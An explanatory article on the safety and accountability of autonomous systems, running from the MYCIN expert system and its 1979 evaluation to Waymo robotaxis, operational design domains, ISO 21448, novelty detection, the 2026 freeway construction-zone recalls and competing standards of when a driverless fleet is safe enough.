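# Safety and Accountability of Autonomous AI Systems in Public Space

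## From expert systems to machines in public space

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones and sidewalk robots. Some government software also counts, because it decides people's cases, whereas older software only advised an official. Researchers who study the safety and accountability of these systems ask how much risk a system may impose on the public, how its makers can know that risk before they release it, and who is responsible when it hurts someone. These questions were rarely urgent in the first decades of artificial intelligence, because programs for practical problems mostly advised specialists, who decided what to do with the advice.

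### How MYCIN reasoned

The best-documented program of that kind is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from specialists to a narrow problem and advises a human user. It grew to about 500 rules. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives an example that runs roughly as follows: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the bacteroides group.

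The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. A fact's certainty factor shows how strongly the program treats the fact as true (1) or false (−1), while a rule's shows how far the evidence should shift belief in the conclusion.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and tested each rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, determining it became a new goal, and MYCIN retrieved the rules for that goal. If no rule could determine it, the program prompted the physician for the answer.

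Suppose that the laboratory is certain of the stain (1.0), nearly certain of the shape (0.9) and less sure about the oxygen (0.7). MYCIN took the smallest of the three values, on the reasoning that joint conditions are only as strong as the weakest one, and multiplied it by the rule's own factor, giving 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If another rule supported bacteroides with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN added half of the remaining doubt, bringing the total to 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71. Contrary evidence of −0.4 would then reduce the total to (0.71 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.52.

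That last formula fixed a flaw in the original, which, according to the project's retrospective chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, subtracted the evidence against a hypothesis from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2 below which MYCIN ignored a hypothesis. The revised formula, in use from about 1977, leaves the total at about 0.99 in the same case.

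A deeper weakness remained in that each rule was a self-contained module and the arithmetic ignored where evidence came from. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people died at Chernobyl. Three independent reports should raise belief much more than three copied from one source, but the certainty-factor model treats the two cases identically.

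MYCIN performed well in spite of this because the physician needed a drug that would cover a handful of likely organisms, and the exact ranking among them mattered little. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital, who analysed the model in 1976, saw that its limits could matter far more in other fields. If the program had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been good reason to doubt that the one with the highest score was right. The rule-writers also gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so a figure that looked like a probability also included a judgement about acceptable harm.

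### The evaluation of 1979

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, ran a blinded test of the program. A physician unfamiliar with its methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions: one each from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, plus the treatment the patient had actually received. They presented the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format to eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis. These specialists graded the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

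The evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, meaning equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable organism, as did those of three of the five specialists and of the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors achieved this by prescribing more drugs. In six of the eight cases in which they gave two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough.

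The study covered only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two verdicts out of eighty. This is good evidence that the program prescribed about as well as specialists did, but weak evidence that it prescribed better. The study also tested only part of the work. MYCIN received a written summary of each case, so somebody had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings.

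No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the retrospective, gives mostly mundane reasons. Physicians were content with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy machine, a session could take half an hour to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, funding to extend the rules was hard to find, and the builders had grown more interested in their next system. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge obsolete.

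ONCOCIN, MYCIN's successor for cancer treatment, entered limited clinical use in May 1981. It required physicians to spend five to seven minutes at a terminal instead of filling in a form by hand.

### Three protections

Much of MYCIN's safety came from its narrow domain, its expert users and its inability to act, rather than from the quality of its rules. The program chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the retrospective's closing chapter, recommends the approach for problems that fit a "closed world" with a bounded vocabulary, and for data that arrive as one snapshot rather than a continuous stream. The physician using MYCIN had seen the patient and could recognise and discard a bad suggestion. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the opening screen, which introduced a program "designed to advise you". Its output was text,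 so a mistake could reach the patient only if a physician signed it.

Machines that act without supervision are not new either. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) cites London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains run automatically and have a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks, and the signalling system controls every train. Like an expert system, the railway operates in a narrow domain, but no person reviews its decisions before they take effect. Autonomous cars also act without that review, but public roads are not a narrow domain.

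McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a repeating cycle in which the machine senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, decides and acts. With MYCIN, people did the sensing and acting. Automated driving has developed largely through machines taking over those two steps.

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. It took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained the network on examples instead of writing rules for recognising the road, and it adjusted its internal weights until its steering matched the correct answer. ALVINN had both sensors and control of a vehicle, but it drove slowly along a path on the university campus, with people on board who could stop it. Unlike MYCIN, which displayed the rule it was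 working on when a physician typed WHY, ALVINN had no such rule to display.

In March 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished the course of about 140 miles, and the best covered a little over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's entry won. DARPA held its Urban Challenge in November 2007 at a disused air base in California. Vehicles had to obey traffic law among other robots and cars with human drivers, and six finished. All three events took place on closed courses, and officials could halt any vehicle by radio.

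Google recruited leading members of the DARPA teams for the project it started in 2009 and later renamed Waymo. For years its cars drove on public roads with a trained safety driver behind the wheel. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. By then, none of the three protections remained. The cars carry customers with no particular knowledge of the system and drive among pedestrians who are not using it at all.

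Automated vehicles come mostly from robotics, control engineering and machine learning rather than from expert systems. In 1987, when expert systems were at their commercial peak, Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich had a van driving itself at 96 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. The van predicted how the road would look a moment later and corrected the prediction against camera images. Some automated vehicles also used hand-written rules, for instance to work out whose turn it was at an intersection in the Urban Challenge, but these rules relied on perception and control methods developed independently of MYCIN. The rule-based programs that government agencies use to process claims descend more directly from expert systems.

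Both traditions tend to judge a system within a bounded task. Yu and colleagues tested whether MYCIN chose acceptable drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the organism, not whether it was a good doctor in general. Developers of driverless cars likewise limit their claims to stated roads and conditions, and they have a technical vocabulary for doing so.

### The vocabulary of automated driving

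An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, from steering, braking and accelerating to watching the road and responding to what happens there. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard J3016 most regulators and companies follow, sorts vehicles into six levels by how they divide this work between machine and human.

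| Level | The machine's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | All of the driving |
| 1 | Steering or speed, but not both together | The rest of the driving, and constant supervision |
| 2 | Steering and speed together | Watching the road and correcting the machine at all times |
| 3 | The whole driving task, within stated conditions | Taking over when the machine requests it |
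| 4 | The whole driving task and its own fallback to safety, within stated conditions | None while the system is engaged |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a human could drive | None while the system is engaged |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the human and the vehicle. They don't measure quality, so a poor Level 4 vehicle can be more dangerous than a good Level 2 one. The manufacturer in effect assigns the level itself, because the level depends on what the vehicle was designed to do.

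The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, roads, speeds, weather and light for which the makers designed the system. Companies both narrow and widen these limits. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo halted its freeway driving in California for more than two months in 2026 and resumed it at the end of July. In August the state approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego. An ODD is a looser boundary than MYCIN's list of 120 organisms because it restricts where and when a car may drive but not what the car may meet there, which can include events that no designer foresaw.

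A Level 4 vehicle must also be able to reach a stable state, such as a safe stop, when it cannot continue because a sensor has failed or a storm has pushed conditions outside the ODD. This state is called the minimal risk condition. The risk is minimal relative to the circumstances: a stop on the shoulder and a stop in a live traffic lane are both stable, but they expose other people to very different dangers.

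### What operates in public now

Robotaxis are the largest Level 4 deployment among the public. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counts 15 US cities with Waymo service at the end of October 2026, and the company gave 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cites a report from the news site Semafor that the company aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

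California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's data shows 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars covered 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter. For 47.9% of those miles they had no rider aboard, so the only people exposed to them were people who had not ordered a ride.

Other machines operate on a smaller scale or away from dense traffic. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Starship Technologies, whose knee-high robots carry food and groceries along sidewalks, had made more than nine million deliveries by late 2025. The drone company Zipline, which started by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, made its millionth delivery in April 2024.

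When MYCIN gave poor advice, the physician who signed the prescription answered for it. A driverless car has no obvious counterpart to that physician, and three terms help separate the questions this raises. Responsibility means deserving blame or credit for an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. One can apply without the others. For example, a company may have to compensate victims of a crash in full even though none of its engineers did anything blameworthy.

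## What makes an environment open

MYCIN could name only the 120 organisms on its list, and it treated anything outside the list as nonexistent. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. Raymond Reiter gave it its standard form in 1978, in work on databases. Under this assumption, a program may treat as false anything the database does not contain or imply. If an airline's schedule shows no direct flight from Oslo to Perth, there is no such flight. The inference is sound because the airline decides which flights it runs. Nobody has that authority over a street, which is an open environment, meaning that no designer can list in advance all the objects, events and behaviours that may turn up there.

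### The possible, the known and the modelled

In *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, distinguishes three nested universes. The possible universe contains everything that could happen and has no obvious bound. The known universe is the part of it that the designers are aware of, and the modelled universe is the part of the known universe that the system can represent. A designer may know that people ride horses on public roads and still build a car with no category for a horse. More work can close this gap between the known and the modelled. The gap between the possible and the known is harder to close because nobody knows what is in it.

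Dietterich ran into this problem while counting stream insects, whose mix of species reveals which pollutants have been in the water. His group trained a classifier on about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of stream animals, and it identified roughly 90% of them correctly. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. The classifier would assign everything in the net to one of its 54 groups. The researchers then tried to screen out items that belonged to none of the groups. In 2011 they estimated that, if the screen was set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it would accept one in five of these items and reject one in five specimens that did belong. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until somebody solved this problem.

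An environment is open when its designer cannot state in advance everything that might occur in it. Complexity, chance and noise do not by themselves make an environment open, because the designer may still be able to state what might occur without knowing what will. Chess has more positions than any computer could visit, but they all follow from rules that fit on a page. Backgammon adds chance, but the dice have six faces and known odds. A laser range finder gives noisy readings, but an engineer can measure the errors beforehand and allow for them.

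Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, illustrate open environments with altered games of chess. The board gains extra columns, captured pieces return after a delay, or all the pieces slide forward one square every three turns. More practice at ordinary chess would not prepare a program for these changes.

The examples come from SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built programs, and six separate teams invented surprises that the builders could not see beforehand. DARPA insisted on this separation because a change that the designer has already thought of is not truly new, a criticism that also applies to much in-house testing. Some programs coped with a change without detecting it accurately, because their method did not depend on the detail that had changed. A car that keeps its distance from every solid object is protected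 in the same way, since it does not need to identify the object.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers cases in which every part works as designed but the vehicle still does something dangerous because the design was inadequate for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed sensor. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely.

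| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: situations the system demonstrably handles | Area 2: hazards the engineers have found and must remove or control |
| Unknown | Area 4: situations nobody has considered, which would cause no harm | Area 3: hazards nobody has found yet |

Testing is meant to shrink the right-hand column. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances that expose a weakness, such as a low sun directly behind a white truck. Finding one moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. The engineers then improve the software, add a sensor or exclude the circumstance from the operational design domain (ODD), and test again to show that the scenario now belongs in area 1. They also search for further unknowns through road driving and randomised simulation. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it does not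 require area 3 to be empty.

By definition, nobody can count what is in area 3, so its size has to be estimated indirectly. One classic method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the share of surprises that have occurred only once. If a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises and 600 of them were the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a 60% chance of being a new kind. This estimate holds only if conditions stay the same and somebody notices and logs every surprise. When a pedestrian avoids a collision by jumping aside, the near miss may never be logged.

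### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a road network has 10,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, and a car meets each kind on average once in 100 million miles. A human driver would not expect to meet any particular kind in a lifetime, but would meet a surprise of some kind on average once every 10,000 miles, a distance many Americans drive in a year.

Suppose the developers fix each kind completely and permanently the first time any car in the fleet encounters it. After *M* million miles, the share of kinds the fleet has not encountered is e^(−*M*/100).

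| Fleet miles | Kinds not yet met | Average miles between surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 9,900 | 10,100 |
| 10 million | 9,050 | 11,100 |
| 100 million | 3,680 | 27,200 |
| 230 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 460 million | 100 | 1 million |

A million miles of testing, with about a hundred successful repairs, improves the total by 1%. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long used similar reasoning to argue that finding and fixing surprises on the road is not enough to make a vehicle safe.

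A fleet that drove 33.3 million miles a quarter, as Waymo did in California in the third quarter of 2026, would take about 21 months to achieve a tenfold improvement. But it is generous to assume that every kind of surprise is equally common. If half the surprises instead came from 5,000 kinds as rare as before, and half from 500,000 kinds a hundred times rarer, the starting rate would still be one every 10,000 miles. After 230 million miles, the fleet would have dealt with nine-tenths of the first group but very few of the second, and it would still meet a surprise every 18,600 miles.

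The example also assumes that repairs work. If only half of them do, each tenfold improvement takes 460 million miles.

### Construction zones

Waymo's experience on freeways in 2026 puts that last assumption in doubt. The company had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 13 occasions on which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reports that one passenger feared for their life.

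Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had mitigations in place, restricted it again after 18 May, and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It carried out the recall remotely between 16 and 29 June, with a software update that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to return on 25 June, but not until the end of July in California.

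The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates these entries to 5 November, but 9 November fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which places them in the week before 17 November. Separately, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

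California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and saying that earlier corrective actions had failed to prevent a recurrence. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway service in every market. Waymo also recalled 4,488 vehicles and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

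Whether a scenario counts as known under ISO 21448 depends on how coarsely one describes it. Roadworks are common, so at the level of "construction zone" these events look like known hazards that the engineers had not controlled. But nobody can list every layout a construction zone might have, because crews set out cones by hand, close a ramp with or without closing the lane beyond it, and change the layout overnight. The June update may well have dealt with the layouts of April and May but not with others that the software does not treat as similar.

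The events also clustered by date, which a calculation that treats surprises as independent leaves out. Five of the April events happened on one day, all seven in May on another, and three in November on a third. When human drivers meet a confusing row of cones, they make different mistakes and many make none, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake there until somebody intervenes.

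### Can a car tell that it has left its ODD?

Taking the cars off freeways was an effective use of the ODD because it ended the exposure at once, but humans made that decision after the incidents. For the ODD to protect people before an incident, the vehicle itself must detect when conditions have moved outside the limits.

A car can easily check limits on its location, the time and the type of road. Other limits are harder to check in an open environment because they depend on perception, and the car must detect something that its designers may not have trained it to recognize.

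Researchers have worked on ways to detect unfamiliar input since ALVINN, Pomerleau's road-following network. Dietterich recalls that Pomerleau gave the network a second output for reconstructing the camera image it had just received. A network trained on ordinary roads would reconstruct them well and anything else badly, so a poor reconstruction was a reason to distrust the steering angle. Very few people have made this method work with modern deep networks.

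A more successful method uses the classifier's own scores. An image classifier computes a score for every category it has learned and picks the highest. If even the highest score is low, the software flags the image as unfamiliar. Researchers measure such detectors by the probability that a new kind of object will be rated as more unfamiliar than a known one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results that Dietterich reviews for this method mostly fall between 0.7 and 0.9, which makes it useful but far from guaranteed to catch unfamiliar objects.

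He attributes the shortfall to how these networks detect novelty: they respond to missing familiar features but not to new ones. An elephant with wings still counts as an elephant, because its trunk and ears score as usual and nothing in the network responds to the wings. A familiar object half hidden behind a van may set off a false alarm because some of its usual features are missing. By the same logic, a closed lane could be hard to flag, since it has the same asphalt, markings and barriers as any other lane and only the cones are new. Waymo's filing describes its failures too generally to show whether this happened.

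An autonomous system can detect a hazard and still fail to respond safely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo described cars that detected a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross on a faster road, and slowed down but did not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These measures kept the cars away from places that might flood, so the company relied less on the cars to respond correctly to floodwater.

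### When stopping is the hazard

The minimal risk condition is usually a stop, and the danger a stopped car causes depends on what the people around it are trying to do.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle that met a tractor-trailer backing slowly towards it. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle could not reverse, and the two collided.

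The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused the same difficulty across a city. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across a large area. Waymo's software treated dark signals as four-way stops, and the company said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. In some cases, a car also sent a confirmation request to remote assistance, the staff who advise or authorise a vehicle while it still drives itself. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment. With so many signals out at once, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended service that evening.

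The check was prudent for a single car at a dark signal, but problems arose when a large part of the fleet needed it in the same few hours. Testing each car's behaviour separately would not have revealed this weakness, because it lay in a resource that all the cars shared. To fix it, Waymo gave its cars information about outages so that they could proceed with fewer checks, which removes the queue but also makes the cars somewhat less cautious.

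Emergency scenes leave less time for waiting, and a stop that is stable for the car and its passenger can still block the only route to a fire. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. According to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public". Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

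California in effect lets emergency officials at the scene change a fleet's operational design domain (ODD) while the cars are on the road. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. An official can also send an electronic request that marks off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This should keep more cars from arriving, but it helps less when fire hoses and engines have already boxed a car in, and someone at the scene must take the time to make the request.

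### Does experience close the gap?

Developers can plausibly reply that once a fleet has driven far enough, and has a good simulator and a model trained on very broad data, it should encounter fewer and fewer situations that are new to it.

In 2021 Cummings doubted that engineers could keep up by collecting more training data for each newly found gap, which she called "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". She also thought that machine learning would be unable to handle the informal negotiation between drivers for the foreseeable future. However, the number of rides Waymo's cars now give suggests that they can handle at least some unfamiliar scenes.

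Dietterich also thinks that foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data before adapting them to particular tasks, have brought the modelled universe close to the known one. His example is the Onewheel, an electric board that balances on a single central wheel. A network trained on a short list of road users might classify its rider as a pedestrian and so predict walking pace. A network trained far more broadly may have no Onewheels in its training data either, but it should have the features to represent one and distinguish it from everything that is in the data. Dietterich cautions that what these models learn may be unreliable.

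Simulation extends the search for hazards to events too rare or too dangerous to wait for. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model, that can generate scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Hodge and colleagues do something similar on a laptop. One language model writes scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the result. The scores determine whether the next round varies a near-failure or tries a new kind of situation. The method found more hazards in simulation than the standard techniques they compared it with, but it starts from a written description of the environment and can expose only failures the simulator can reproduce. It searches known situations more thoroughly, and goes beyond them only when the language model combines familiar things in a way nobody had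 considered.

Such combinations of familiar conditions matter on real roads. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's other recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

The freeway closures are the best recent evidence against the developers' reply. Waymo had years of driving experience, an advanced simulator and a repair aimed at this problem, but its cars still entered closed lanes eleven times in forty days. Such entries were rare per mile. At its summer pace, the fleet would have driven about 14 million miles in California alone over the same period, although only the freeway miles are relevant. But the people at risk were road workers on foot beside fast traffic, and an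 average over all miles is a poor measure of the danger to them.

Holder and colleagues use the term open-world AI only for systems that detect a novelty and adapt to it immediately and on their own. They contrast this with automated driving, where developers collect data from the fleet, retrain the software and issue a new version. After the events of 18 May, this process took six weeks to update every driverless car. After the November events, it had produced no permanent fix by the end of the month, and Waymo's cars stayed off the freeways.

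## What counts as safe enough

California officials barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of a repeated failure, not the number of casualties. People may mean different standards when they call an automated vehicle safe enough, and the same vehicle can meet one and fail another.

### Six standards applied to one fleet

The table is for a hypothetical fleet of 40,000 robotaxis that drives 2 billion miles a year. It compares the yearly deaths in the fleet's crashes with the deaths expected if average human drivers drove the same distance on the same roads.

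| Deaths among | Human drivers | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 14 | 5 |
| Pedestrians | 4 | 2 |
| Cyclists | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

Most of the cyclists die because of one mistake that a careful human driver would not make. When a rider swings out to pass a parked car, the software predicts that the rider is leaving the road, so the robotaxi does not slow down.

The lowest standard is to be as safe as the **average human driver**, and that average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. The fleet easily meets this standard, with half as many deaths as average human drivers.

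An **attentive and sober driver** is harder to beat. Suppose that impaired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of the miles but are involved in the crashes that cause 8 of the 20 deaths. That leaves 12 deaths over the other drivers' 1.8 billion miles, or about 13 per 2 billion. The fleet still passes, but a fleet with 15 deaths would fail this test despite beating the average driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase comes from criminal law, where driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous. Courts apply the standard to what a driver did on one occasion, and a good record elsewhere is no defence. If regulators judge an automated fleet in the same way, it can fail the standard because of one careless manoeuvre, even if its overall record is good.

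A **positive risk balance** means that the roads are safer with autonomous vehicles than without them. A German government ethics commission made this a condition of licensing in 2017. Whether a robotaxi fleet meets the condition depends on which journeys it replaces. Suppose the fleet has 10 deaths a year, and human drivers would have had 20 over the same miles. If every robotaxi mile replaces a mile by car, the fleet saves 10 lives a year. But Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders. If half the fleet's miles replace bus and train journeys with a tenth of the risk, there would have been 11 deaths without the fleet, so it saves one life. If the share is 60%, slightly more people die with the fleet than without it.

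**Absence of unreasonable risk** is the usual standard in automotive engineering. ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults, defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in its context. Engineers assess each hazard separately, so they cannot offset the fleet's danger to cyclists with the drunk-driving crashes it avoids. The fleet probably fails this standard, though the definition leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

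British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk **as far as reasonably practicable**. Since a 1949 court decision, this has meant taking any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a change costing £50 a car each year would prevent two of the three cyclist deaths. The company would pay £2 million, or £1 million for each death prevented, and British officials value preventing a road death at more than £2 million. The fleet therefore fails until the company makes the change. A more dangerous fleet could pass if no reasonably practicable improvement was left and its remaining risk was tolerable.

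The fleet performs well on total deaths but poorly on a particular hazard. Much of the disagreement over when to release automated vehicles is about whether total deaths are enough to judge safety by.

### The case for early deployment

The best-known argument for releasing automated cars early comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The paper models releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and compares this with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and all the long-term ones, where the difference often exceeded half a million American lives.

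The argument rests on four premises:

1. Cars slightly safer than the average driver prevent deaths as soon as they replace human driving.
2. Cars improve with experience on the road, so an earlier start brings forward the larger gains that come later.
3. Deaths prevented may be set against deaths caused.
4. A lower total justifies the policy, whoever the remaining victims are.

The first is correct as arithmetic, but the immediate gain is small. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles at 10% less risk, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths.

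It also assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. Where human drivers average ten deaths in a billion miles, such a fleet would average nine, and a count of that size commonly varies by three through chance. At release, a regulator could not distinguish this fleet from one that was 10% worse than human drivers. One reason to require a wider margin is to avoid approving the worse fleet by mistake.

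Most of the half-million lives must therefore be saved in later years, when the cars are better and more numerous, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise. Developers do learn from released fleets, but Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that a repair can fail. Developers also learn from simulation and from cars with safety drivers, so only the additional learning counts as a benefit of early release. That benefit may still be considerable, since hiring safety drivers for hundreds of millions of miles would be very expensive.

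A bad crash can also delay the deployment of driverless vehicles. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later closed the service.

The British government accepts a milder form of the argument. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on its draft safety principles, argues that a standard above careful and competent driving would slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits. The department's position depends less on this claim than the RAND study's does, because the department already sets its standard above the average driver.

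A familiar moral objection to the third premise is that nobody may kill one person to save two. But a company that releases a fleet does not select a victim, and beforehand everyone has some chance of being saved by it. If each person's risk falls, even someone who later dies in a robotaxi crash had good reason to accept the policy. This defence of netting is strong when the risk falls for everybody, but a company cannot use it if its cars put some people at greater risk than before.

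Airbags are a useful precedent. In the United States, early models killed fewer than 300 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children, and saved thousands of others. Regulators kept airbags compulsory but changed the rules in 1997 so that manufacturers could fit less forceful ones. The net saving of lives justified having airbags, but not leaving in a danger that engineers could remove.

### Who bears the risk

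A robotaxi passenger chooses the risk and gets a ride in return, but a cyclist on the same street is exposed to the risk without choosing it or getting a ride. Car occupants also receive most of the imagined fleet's benefit, with nine fewer deaths among them each year and one more among cyclists.

Lack of consent alone cannot settle the matter, because nobody asked cyclists to accept human drivers either. Their stronger complaint is that the fleet makes them worse off. The American legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people who expose each other to similar risks have no grievance over it, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk than he faces owes his victims compensation. Two motorists impose roughly similar risks on each other, but a robotaxi company clearly imposes a much greater risk on a cyclist than the cyclist imposes on it, as does an ordinary motorist.

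Public bodies can consent on behalf of a city. Transport for London must agree before the government may permit a driverless passenger service there, though it has no say over testing, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. A democratic decision is the most realistic substitute for individual consent, but if most voters travel by car, it poorly protects the minority who don't.

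Whether the lower total can excuse the extra cyclist's death depends first on whether the company can prevent that death. With a £50 repair available, the company is weighing cyclists' lives against £2 million a year, not against passengers' lives. If there were no repair, the company could narrow the operational design domain to exclude streets where cyclists often pass parked cars. This would lose some of the benefit, but much less than withdrawing the fleet would.

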